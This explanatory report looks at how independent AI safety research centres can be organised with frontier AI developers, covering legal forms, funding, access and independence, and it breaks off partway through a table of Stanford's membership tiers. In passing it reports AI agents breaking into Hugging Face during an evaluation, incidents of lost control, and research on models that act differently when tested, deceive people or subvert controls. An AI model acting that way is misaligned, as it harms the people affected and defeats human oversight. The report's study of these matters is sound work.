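# Organising independent AI safety research centres in partnership with frontier AI developers

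## What an independent safety research centre is and why it would work with developers

An independent AI safety research centre is an organisation, usually part of a university or closely tied to one, whose staff study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The staff decide for themselves what to study and publish. Such a centre has good reason to work with the companies that build these systems, because they own most of what the research needs. A company may give the centre money, computing time or access to unreleased models. The difficulty is that the centre then relies on the goodwill of the companies whose products it examines.

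Two recent launches show how much the arrangements vary. In November 2026 New York State opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. According to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*, more than 80 researchers there will test advanced systems using Empire AI, the state's shared academic computing project. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is an independent non-profit with a narrower subject. The government put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic each added £100 million in credits for their models, as Engadget reported in *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

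A research centre does different work from the auditors, regulators and standards bodies that also deal with AI safety. If someone suspected that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, a research centre would find out whether this happens, in which models and why, even if that took years. A standards body would turn the finding into an agreed test procedure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An auditor would check whether a particular company had followed the procedure, and a regulator could order the company to follow it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that its new institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe.

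In practice, the work of research centres and assessors overlaps. METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, publishes research and also examines individual companies. Some assessors have published their contract terms in detail, which makes those contracts useful to anyone planning a centre.

### The basic terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. The term does not cover organisations that only use these models, such as a hospital that pays for Claude to summarise its notes. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remarked in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

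The same authors define safety research as work to reduce the risks of misuse and accident that stem from a system's own characteristics, such as dangerous capabilities or a tendency to act in ways its makers did not intend. Researchers measure those characteristics, look for training methods that curb them and work out how to deploy systems safely. Safety research includes an experiment on whether a chatbot can help a novice grow a pathogen, but not a study of how AI affects office rents.

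Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and time on those chips. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) cites an AI agent that learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. Training it took nine days on 720 chips, which comes to a few hundred thousand dollars for a single experiment.

Model access is what an outsider is allowed to do with a model. With the least access, a researcher can send it questions and read the answers, as any paying customer can. With more, she might read the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. With more still, she might study the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, or test an unreleased version.

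Independence is harder to define. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that its evaluators hold no equity in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A professor with no shares or consulting fee meets these conditions, but the company may still choose which models she sees or hold back her paper for months. A fuller definition covers a centre's ability to choose its questions, obtain what it needs to answer them, publish the answers and keep operating after displeasing a funder.

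### A short history

Companies have been paying into shared university centres for about fifty years. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation began to support cooperative research centres, in which several firms pay fees to a university and share in the results.

University groups concerned with advanced AI came later. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with a wider brief, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI followed in 2016. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field took formal shape at about that time. In November 2023, the UK founded its AI Safety Institute, which it called the first state-backed organisation of its kind.

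Demand for outside researchers rose sharply in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several similar admissions followed. By November, California was suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of lost control, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include assessment by an external party, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

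### Four questions about independence

Independence comes apart into four questions, and they apply to public sponsors as much as to companies:

1. Who sets the research agenda?
2. Who controls access to models, data and compute?
3. Who can stop or delay publication?
4. What happens to the centre if a sponsor leaves?

The same agreement can be reassuring on some questions about independence and worrying on others. Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI and set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, which would satisfy someone who judged independence by funding alone.

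The other terms are more mixed. The two sides agreed in advance to focus on the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training to catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce may bring some of its own tools, so it partly sets the agenda. (Goodfire, another lab that OpenAI admitted that month, has less distance from OpenAI. ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.) OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides every request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

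Transluce also has editorial control of its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI sees the text first and can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR obtained better terms from Anthropic in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Yet evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish anything, so outsiders can't infer much about how free a partner is from who sponsors it.

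If OpenAI ended the pilot, Transluce could still pay its staff, but the assessment would end because OpenAI supplies the compute, devices and desks. The AI Biosecurity Lab would lose more if a sponsor left, since company credits, counted at face value, make up two thirds of its £300 million. The lab cannot pay salaries with credits, and it presumably cannot spend one company's credits on a rival's models.

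Public sponsors also change their priorities. The UK's 2023 plan for its institute listed bias and other societal harms among the subjects for early testing, but in 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit.

### What each party has and lacks

Developers hold the models, the largest stocks of compute and the records of what went wrong when people used their systems. Researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said developers also have very good staff and data on how people use AI at large scale. But companies lack credibility. One interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, complained that they have a business interest in making their models look extremely robust. Companies also tend to lack formal ethics review for experiments on people. The manager's non-profit lacks it too, and gets round the problem by funding students at universities.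 Even a candid company cannot publish everything because, as Anthropic points out, some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Universities can offer ethics boards, students and a reputation for neutrality. Fourteen of the 17 people in those interviews worked in universities, so the praise for academic neutrality deserves slightly less weight. Tenure is a more reliable advantage, since a tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result and keep her job. Togelius and Yannakakis, who are both tenured, add that academics can try ideas that should fail in theory and do work that a company's public relations department would never approve.

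They say universities lack more than chips, so a company that donates compute to an academic lab removes only one of the obstacles to running large AI experiments. A typical lab consists mostly of doctoral students, each of whom needs an individual project and several first-author papers within a few years. A large AI experiment needs many people working on one project for months or years, much of it on unglamorous software engineering, and the resulting paper has only one first author.

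Governments can compel companies to act, and they have secure facilities and classified knowledge. The UK government argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive information. But governments usually do not have the models. When the UK institute began, it relied on companies to share information voluntarily, and ministers conceded that nobody outside the companies could verify the tests they ran on themselves.

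### The case for working with developers

Ho and colleagues suggested that safety research may go best close to where developers build the systems, because researchers there understand the processes they are trying to make safe and the company keeps some safety expertise in-house. They had no data for this, and several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. The team wants to know whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert the controls on it, and whether models do so while OpenAI is using them internally (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Examining the finished product cannot answer either question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes other things that only someone working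 inside the company can do, such as following the decisions about how to build and deploy a model and talking to the employees who make them.

An independent centre can work with more than one developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

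A sceptic could reply that most safety research doesn't need such help from developers. Ho and colleagues themselves note that researchers can develop tests and deliberately try to make a model misbehave through an API, the standard interface that lets one program send requests to another. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, does require the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Togelius and Yannakakis think that researchers barely understand the models anyone can download, and that there is plenty of work to do in taking them apart and finding ways to break them.

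The sceptic is right that much of the field's research doesn't need a company's help, so a new centre would do well to count how many of its planned projects do before it signs an agreement. But studying training runs and internal use does require that help, and these subjects are important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

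### The case against

Dependence on developers is the most obvious danger. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate it, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A Reuters report carried by NDTV said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Dependence can influence research even if no company censors anything, because a researcher who hopes to have her access renewed has a reason to choose gentler questions.

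Developers also gain reputational cover from these partnerships. OpenAI announced its four assessors in the month that California sued it, and a company in that position benefits from naming respected labs as partners, whatever the terms allow. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objected that the assessors had limited access, that OpenAI could in many cases approve the people involved, and that both sides described the work as "collaborations". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the article's objections. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was friendlier, judging the partners credible and the work valuable, but still concluded that the arrangement did not meet the September pledge.

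Ho and colleagues feared that a large outside project would pull safety researchers away from the companies, where they may do more good, and proposed dual appointments or advisory roles to address this. Universities fear, with some reason, that they will lose talent to the companies, since a partnership introduces a centre's best students to their most likely future employer.

The best answer to these objections is that, without partnerships, the public would have mostly the companies' own word. Partial access can still yield knowledge, provided that researchers may say what they did not see. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at OpenAI, later extended to six in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.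 Mother Jones reasonably criticises the investigation for this, but readers know about the weakness because the investigators were free to report it. Apollo Research negotiated a similar freedom, called "meta-transparency", which is the right to explain in public the conditions and limits of its work.

That freedom is a fair answer to the charge of reputational cover. It does much less to address researchers' dependence on developers. They can list the requests that a company refused, but they are unlikely to list the projects they never proposed for fear of a refusal. Protection against that self-censorship has to come from who employs and pays the researchers.

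## Choosing a legal form and a host

A centre's legal form determines who employs its researchers, and therefore who could dismiss them over an unwelcome paper. It also determines who signs the agreement with a developer. Most university centres have no legal existence apart from the university, so a developer that lends one an unreleased model contracts with the university. The university's lawyers negotiate the terms, and its administrators answer for any leak. The director of a free-standing non-profit can sign the agreement herself, perhaps within days, but she has to find her own lawyers, insurance and secure computers.

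Founders have roughly six forms to choose from. The starting times below are rough estimates, counted from the decision to go ahead.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who signs contracts | Who can close it | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | The university | The university's research office | The university, sometimes a single faculty | Months, if it borrows staff and rooms |
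| University laboratory with one corporate sponsor | The university, though company scientists may work alongside | The university and the company | Either party, by leaving or not renewing | Most of a year, largely for negotiation |
| Government-sponsored contractor | The university or non-profit that holds the contract | The contractor, within the agency's limits | The agency, by not renewing | One to two years |
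| Government institute | The government | The parent department | Ministers or the legislature | Weeks or months |
| Free-standing non-profit | The non-profit | Its director | Its board, or its funders by leaving | Weeks or months |
| Endowed institute | The institute | Its director | Its trustees, within the terms of the gift | Years, largely for raising the capital |

Consortia of member companies are usually based in universities. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with funding from carmakers and the US government, is instead a free-standing non-profit.

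University centres and government institutes can start quickly because their host employs the staff, runs the payroll and provides a building. The host can also withdraw this support, and in the past few years hosts have done so at some of the best-known institutions in the field.

### University centres

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, although funders were still willing to support it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it, and the university placed it in the Faculty of Philosophy. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) calls it arguably the most influential AI governance group in the world. Its annual funding grew from about £1 million to several million pounds, largely from philanthropists. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty barred it from fundraising or hiring starting in 2020,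 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Oxford said little in public about its reasons, so this account comes mostly from one side. Scott Wallsten, who runs the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, blames university politics rather than poor work or a lack of funds. If he is right, founders who worry only about their sponsors are overlooking the risk from their host. A philosophy faculty exists mainly to teach and employ philosophers, and it may see little benefit in a large multidisciplinary group that raises its own money and needs constant administrative help.

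The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but became a separate non-profit in 2021, so it stayed open when the university closed the institute in 2024.

Before accepting a host, a founder can ask for certain protections. She could ask that the centre report to the university's head of research instead of one department, and that it have a standing right to hire with money it has already raised. She could also ask for a year's notice of closure and a written promise that grants, data and the centre's name can move with the staff. A university will probably resist some of this, since funders normally award grants to the institution, not the director. But the right to hire would have mattered a great deal at Oxford, where the hiring freeze came more than three years before the closure and the institute shrank after it.

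### Laboratories with one corporate sponsor

A single company can give a university laboratory more money and closer access than a group of sponsors would, but the university gives up more in return. Berkeley has tried single-company sponsorship twice on a large scale.

In November 1998 the University of California, Berkeley made an agreement with a research subsidiary of Novartis, the Swiss pharmaceutical and agricultural company. Novartis would pay the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years, about a third of the department's research budget. The company filled two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the money. It also got the first right to negotiate licences on roughly a third of the department's inventions, including some that came from publicly funded research. Professors could use the company's genetic databases if they signed a confidentiality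 agreement, as an AI researcher today might do to study an unreleased model.

The agreement caused an uproar on campus, and Berkeley's academic senate had an outside team led by Lawrence Busch of Michigan State University review it. In its 2004 report, the team found little sign that Novartis had redirected the department's research, and the company got little of commercial value from the deal. The team still advised Berkeley to avoid agreements that cover whole departments. Berkeley had refused tenure in 2003 to Ignacio Chapela, a professor who had campaigned against the agreement, and the reviewers had little doubt that the agreement had played a role. Berkeley reversed the decision in 2005.

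So the clearest harm fell on a critic who took none of the company's money. Anyone who checked only the sponsored projects for bias would have missed it. The review's reassuring findings also apply less well to AI. Berkeley's plant biologists were not investigating whether Novartis's products were dangerous, so the company had little reason to pressure them. A safety centre might well find that its sponsor's newest model deceives people, which would give the sponsor a strong reason to pressure the centre.

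Novartis merged its agricultural business into a new company, Syngenta, in 2000, and Syngenta let the agreement lapse in 2003. The agreement ended because of this reorganisation, not because a result had displeased Novartis, and AI companies reorganise at least as often.

Berkeley's second agreement was worth ten times as much per year. In February 2007 BP, the oil company, chose Berkeley to lead a new Energy Biosciences Institute, together with the University of Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and promised $500 million over ten years. The parties signed the contract that November. About $35 million a year was for open academic research, mostly on biofuels. Another $15 million or so was for BP's private research, which its own employees would do in leased rooms in the same building.

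BP and the academic partners had equal numbers of seats on the governing board, and the director was a university scientist. The universities owned what their staff invented, but BP could use those inventions in its own field without paying royalties and had the first chance to negotiate an exclusive licence. Researchers from across the partner institutions competed for BP's money, whereas Novartis had attached itself to one department, the fault that Busch's team had criticised most. BP had promised ten years of funding but cut its contribution around 2015 as oil prices fell.

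An AI safety centre could handle secrets by having an open half and a private half, like BP's institute. University staff could work in one set of rooms and publish freely, while company staff worked with confidential models in another. Unfortunately, the research that most needs a developer's help, such as the study of training runs, would have to be done in the private half.

### Government institutes and contractors

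A government can set up an institute faster than almost anyone else, but it can also change the institute's purpose without closing it. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. The institute had $10 million, which Wallsten considers chronic underfunding. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary described its previous mission as "censorship".

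The renamed centre still evaluates frontier models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), although people in the industry doubt that it has the money or expertise for the most complex ones. Wallsten's claim that the government "dismantled" the institute is therefore too strong. Wallsten also says that the government turned the institute's mission from safety to deregulation. The staff thus kept some ability to test models but lost control of what the tests were for. A larger budget would not necessarily have helped, since the UK's institute had £100 million and still lost part of its remit in the same year.

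Wallsten also worries that long-lived government bodies acquire interests and constituencies of their own, answer to whoever approves their budget, and become almost impossible to reform. This seems a little at odds with his complaint that such bodies are fragile, but an agency could be fragile when new and hard to reform decades later.

The federally funded research and development center is an older way for American agencies to get research from people who are not civil servants. A university, non-profit or company runs the center for an agency under a long contract, usually for five years at a time. The contractor employs the staff, so it can pay more than the civil service does. The center may see sensitive information from the agency and its suppliers that an ordinary contractor could not, and in exchange it may not compete with private firms for most other federal work. The Defense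 Department has a similar arrangement with universities, called university-affiliated research centers. The best-known example is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins.

A federally funded research and development centre could suit AI safety if the government itself had models to share, because rules for giving such centres sensitive information already exist. But researchers cannot set one up on their own. A government agency has to want the centre, show that no existing one can meet its need, and usually hold a competition. NIST announced in April 2013 that it planned a centre of this type for cybersecurity, and awarded the contract in September 2014.

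The agency also approves the work, so the contractor depends on officials instead of companies. RAND, which became an independent non-profit in 1948 and worked mainly for the US Air Force, shows that such a contractor can still be influential. Wallsten credits it and affiliated researchers with much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including "second-strike capability", a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But he also reports that RAND's analysts assumed people behave rationally and predictably, which contributed to serious errors in Vietnam. Jean-Loup Samaan, whose study of RAND he cites, traced its later decline to the way federal funding worked, staff moving back and forth between RAND and government, and weaker ties with universities.

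### The centre at Binghamton

New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research combines several of these forms. It belongs to a public university, its lead funder is a private donor, and most of its scientists work for other institutions.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the centre in January 2026. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes $30 million in gifts from a group led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY, the state university system. The $25 million seems to have been less certain than the gifts. According to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the gifts pay for leaders, researchers and their work, while a "proposed" $25 million from the governor and legislature would pay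 for a building and equipment. The centre would use temporary premises while the university lobbied for the state's money.

Public money also came with a harmless condition. As part of the capital funding, Binghamton agreed to bring its branding closer to SUNY's name and logo.

On 10 November 2026 Hochul relaunched the centre as a statewide network. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) reports that participating scientists will remain at their home institutions. The interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who heads research at Columbia, so neither comes from Binghamton or SUNY. In January SUNY had promised an immediate search for leaders, but in November the state was still planning a national recruitment effort. The article also lists the $25 million as an initial SUNY research investment,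 with further state support for operations and buildings.

Borrowing scientists from other institutions allowed the centre to start with a large group on paper. It also makes the centre harder for any one host to close, because none employs everyone. But professors with full-time jobs elsewhere may give the centre only a few hours a week, and their own universities will decide whether this work counts towards promotion.

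The centre's subject changed as well. Binghamton had promised, in its answers to common questions, to build on its professors' existing research, such as detecting AI-generated content, robots that help people with impaired vision, and a framework to reduce clickbait. By November the plan was to test the most advanced models. New areas included formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and the behaviour of AI agents that act on their own. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* adds that researchers will study whether people can manipulate the systems or use them to compromise privacy. The new plan is much closer to safety research in the sense used here. The change came with a governor's announcement, which suggests that the state has a large say in the agenda.

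All the official announcements call the centre independent, but none defines the word. Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) calls it the first "independent AI research center at a public university in the U.S." SUNY uses the word for the centre, its research and Secunda, whom it calls the "independent Chair" of the board of Empire AI, which supplies the centre's computing. In its answers to common questions, the university does not use the word and says that the centre will work with industry. Hochul came closest to a definition in November, when she said that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." In practice, "independent" appears to mean that AI companies do not run the centre.

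The centre's lead donor also chairs the board of Empire AI, which provides the compute, so a quarrel with him could threaten both its funding and its compute. He does not fully control Empire AI, since ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reports that it has about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private money. Neither the announcements nor the university's pages include rules on who may delay a paper or whether the centre may take money from developers, or a plan for continuing once the $30 million runs out. Several million pounds a year supported one institute at Oxford, so the gift might last for some years, but not if the centre began to pay many of its 80 scientists.

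Access is the weaker point. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but it will not give outsiders access to unreleased models. Binghamton's position is therefore roughly the opposite of Transluce's at OpenAI, since no developer approves its staff or reads its reports first, but developers also don't have to show it anything they haven't made public.

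The centre will also work with the state office that registers developers under the same law. This could give its findings more influence, but it may also make companies more cautious about lending it models, since officials might learn of a weakness soon after researchers find it. The centre could ease that concern by publishing a rule on what it passes to the state and when.

### Free-standing and endowed institutes

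A free-standing non-profit avoids the dangers of having a host. METR took this form in 2023, when it separated from the non-profit where it began. But such a body has no tenured posts, no students and usually no ethics board, and failing to win a few grants can force it to close. Wallsten complains that the groups now working on AI governance, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, depend on short grants, which do not suit decade-long research.

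He proposes an endowed institute, funded by the income from a permanent fund. It would have about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, or roughly $860,000 per scholar including all other costs. At a withdrawal rate of 4 to 5 per cent, it would need a fund of $240 million to $300 million. That is far less than the sums proposed for a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. The most detailed of those plans calls for €35 billion and 3,000 staff, and Wallsten expects any such project to set off fights over its location, funding and control.

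He starts by claiming that nobody yet has good concepts for governing AI. He says that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings: research to make systems pursue the intended goals, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering for reliability, and the design of institutions that govern developers. People who use the phrase differently misunderstand each other. He wants economists, computer scientists, game theorists and others to spend ten years or more on the problem, as RAND's strategists did with nuclear weapons.

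The institute's proposer designed each part to avoid a failure he sees in other organisations. Government bodies change with elections, so the institute would have its own board and be located away from political capitals. Universities change their priorities, so it would not belong to one. Industry-funded bodies drift towards whatever all their members can accept, so donors would give the endowment irrevocably and have no further control over the research. The scholars would choose their own topics.

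This form would protect an institute from a sponsor's threat to leave better than any other, but it would do less to limit the founders' influence. Wallsten draws on a 1987 paper by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, about how politicians control agencies, to argue that outside control over a new body is strongest when it is created, because the founders choose the board, the appointment rules and the mandate. A donor who can never take the money back can still fill the first board with friends. An irrevocable gift would also protect an institute that does bad work. Wallsten criticises RAND for having had great influence without democratic oversight, and an institute that no one could defund would be even harder to hold to account. Fixed terms for trustees and a public outside review every few years would help.

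The institute would have no access to proprietary models or training data, and Wallsten thinks it would need none, because its questions are about "actors, incentives, and institutions". Some useful work needs only public documents. Coggins and colleagues, whose paper he cites, analysed OpenAI's published safety framework and found that it allowed the chief executive to override safety decisions. But a scholar could learn whether a chief executive had ever done so only from the company's records or from an employee willing to disclose it.

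Two of the products Wallsten promises are assessments of whether safety frameworks actually constrain companies and analyses of incidents meant to help everyone agree on the facts. Both are difficult to produce without access to the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators needed days on OpenAI's premises to work out what had happened, and an institute without access would have had to wait for their report.

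Wallsten's institute would be unable to study most of the technical questions in AI safety. Its scholars could not find out whether a new model behaves differently when it detects a test, whether a change in training made it more deceptive, or how a company's agents behave inside the company. They could run some experiments on models that anyone can download, but $12 million a year would not pay for both fourteen scholars and much compute. The institute would be a good place to work out what a developer ought to disclose, but a centre that studies the models themselves needs a different form or a partner that has access to them.

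### A standards body founded by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which people may mistake for a research centre. ETV Bharat calls it independent, meaning independent of the government, whereas at Binghamton the word means independent of the companies.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September 2026. The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police their own industry. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is, because that authority answers to a federal regulator with legal powers over it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards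 Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays an account that the White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. In that account, officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's renamed centre at NIST. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will hinder competitors who had no part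 in writing them.

According to the latest reports, from late September, the companies hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. They were also considering several people as scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

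Even if the authority does test models, it will not be a research centre in the sense used here. It would set what developers must check and disclose, whereas a research centre has to be free to show that an accepted test doesn't work. A centre could supply the authority with new tests and still keep that freedom. It should be more careful about accreditation, because if it also assesses companies and needs the authority's approval to do so, the developers it studies will help decide whether it may continue.

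## Deciding who selects and reviews the research

Whatever its legal form, a centre needs a rule for deciding which projects get money and who checks the results. Older partnerships between companies and scientists offer two designs. In one, the companies that pay for the research vote on the projects. In the other, sponsors can suggest topics, but under a set of rules called a firewall, only independent scientists choose the projects, oversee them and review the findings.

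American universities have used voting for decades in the cooperative research centres that the National Science Foundation supports. The Health Effects Institute has used a firewall for its air pollution research since 1980. Voting is quicker and gives companies more reason to join, but a firewall protects the research much better when a result could hurt a sponsor, as will often happen in AI safety.

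### Cooperative research centres

An Industry-University Cooperative Research Center is a consortium of universities and fee-paying members, which may be companies, non-profits or government agencies. The fees fund research by professors and students. The research has to be "pre-competitive", meaning that the researchers intend to publish it and competing companies can work on it together.

The latest full set of rules is in the National Science Foundation's *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)* (solicitation 20-570, 2020). A professor, usually tenured, first submits a preliminary proposal and can then apply for a $20,000 planning grant lasting up to a year. During the grant, the foundation trains the professor's team to run a centre, and the team looks for companies that will commit to joining. If it finds enough companies, the universities apply for five years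 of support, called Phase I, and later for another five. After that the centre has to support itself.

Each participating university is a "site". One of them leads, which means that it recruits members, collects the fees and runs the meetings. In Phase I the foundation gives each site up to $150,000 a year, mainly for administration. In return, the centre must have at least three full memberships and $150,000 in fees for each site. For four universities, the yearly sums are:

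| | Per site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum full memberships, or the equivalent | 3 | 12 |
| Minimum membership fees | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Grant from the foundation | up to $150,000 | up to $600,000 |

Gifts in kind do not count towards the fees, so a developer could not help a centre qualify by donating model credits. A centre also becomes more dependent on its members over time. In Phase II the same four universities would need 16 memberships and $800,000 in fees, while the foundation's grant would fall to $400,000. They could keep the full $600,000 only by recruiting 24 members and collecting $1.2 million.

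At least 90 per cent of the fees must pay for the direct costs of research, such as students' wages. Universities normally add a large charge for overheads to outside grants. If a university added 55 per cent, a common rate in the United States, $600,000 in fees would buy only about $387,000 of research. The rule raises that to at least $540,000. This gives companies a good reason to join, but it does not protect the research from the members' influence.

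The members make their choices through an Industry Advisory Board, on which they all have representatives. The board elects its own chair and recommends which projects to fund and how to divide the money. Formally, the professors who lead the sites receive these recommendations and carry out the work, but they would probably soon lose the fees if they ignored the recommendations.

In August 2026, the National Science Foundation's *IUCRC solicitation* page described the programme as active but closed to proposals, so nobody could apply to start a new centre. The foundation expected to release updated rules later in the year if it had the funds. The sums above are therefore a guide, since the new rules may change them.

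### A funding round at CRAIG

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) won its award from the foundation in 2025. It links Ohio State, Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers universities, and describes itself as the only one of more than 80 active cooperative research centres devoted to responsible AI and its governance. It lists 11 members: American Family Insurance, Cardinal Health, Cisco, Ford, Fortive, Honda, Merck, Meta, Nationwide, NetJets and Worthington Steel. Large companies pay $50,000 and have two votes each, while smaller ones pay $25,000 and have one.

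Meta is the only frontier developer among them. It has two votes out of 22 at most, so it can't decide anything alone. Most of the others are AI customers, who have good reason to want to know what is wrong with the product. They are probably better suited to vote on safety research than a group of AI developers would be.

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) planned its 2026 round to take eleven weeks from call to decision, according to its *Request for Proposals*. On 1 April it invited professors at the four universities to apply and gave them a list of themes it had developed with the members. They had until 27 April to send a brief proposal. By 11 May the centre's leaders and the members would pick eight to ten finalists, give them advice and help them find a collaborator at another of the universities. The finalists would submit full proposals on 20 May and make 20-minute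 pitches to the board in early June. The members would choose the winners by 15 June, and the research would start in August or September.

Usefulness to the members mattered at almost every stage. The application form included a question about how the members could use the results. The judging criteria included responsiveness to industry's needs and the potential for real-world adoption, but not originality, and the call did not provide for outside reviewers. Each winning team would also get an industry adviser to help it find data and keep the work in line with the members' priorities.

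The members chose four projects:

- Rajiv Ramnath's Agent-Guard, a system for auditing which data AI agents access
- Zhiqiang Lin's AgentFuzz, which automates the search for security weaknesses in agents
- Sachin Kumar's work on making agents respect the right order of priority among their instructions and keep records that an auditor can check
- Rakesh Mallipeddi's study of whether "lean" management methods can help companies practise responsible AI on a larger scale

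All four lead researchers work at Ohio State, although the call strongly encouraged teams from several universities. If each award was the usual $50,000 to $75,000, the whole year's research would cost $200,000 to $300,000, about as much as the single Minecraft experiment mentioned earlier.

The first three are worthwhile safety research, especially after a year in which several companies lost control of their agents. No member has reason to fear them. The call had also invited proposals on who should pay when AI injures someone, a subject on which insurers, carmakers and Meta could easily disagree, but none of the winners is studying it. Perhaps nobody proposed such a project, or the proposals were weak. Outsiders can't tell without seeing what the members rejected. A centre that lets its members vote should publish the titles of all the finalists and the vote totals, which would take very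 little effort.

### Stanford's membership programme

Companies can also gain influence over research without a formal vote. The Stanford Center for AI Safety belongs to the university's engineering school and has no connection with the similarly named non-profit cited earlier. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) offers companies three levels of membership, each of which includes the benefits of the one below:

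| Level | Yearly price | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to talks and the annual summit, display of the company's logo, discounts on some executive courses |
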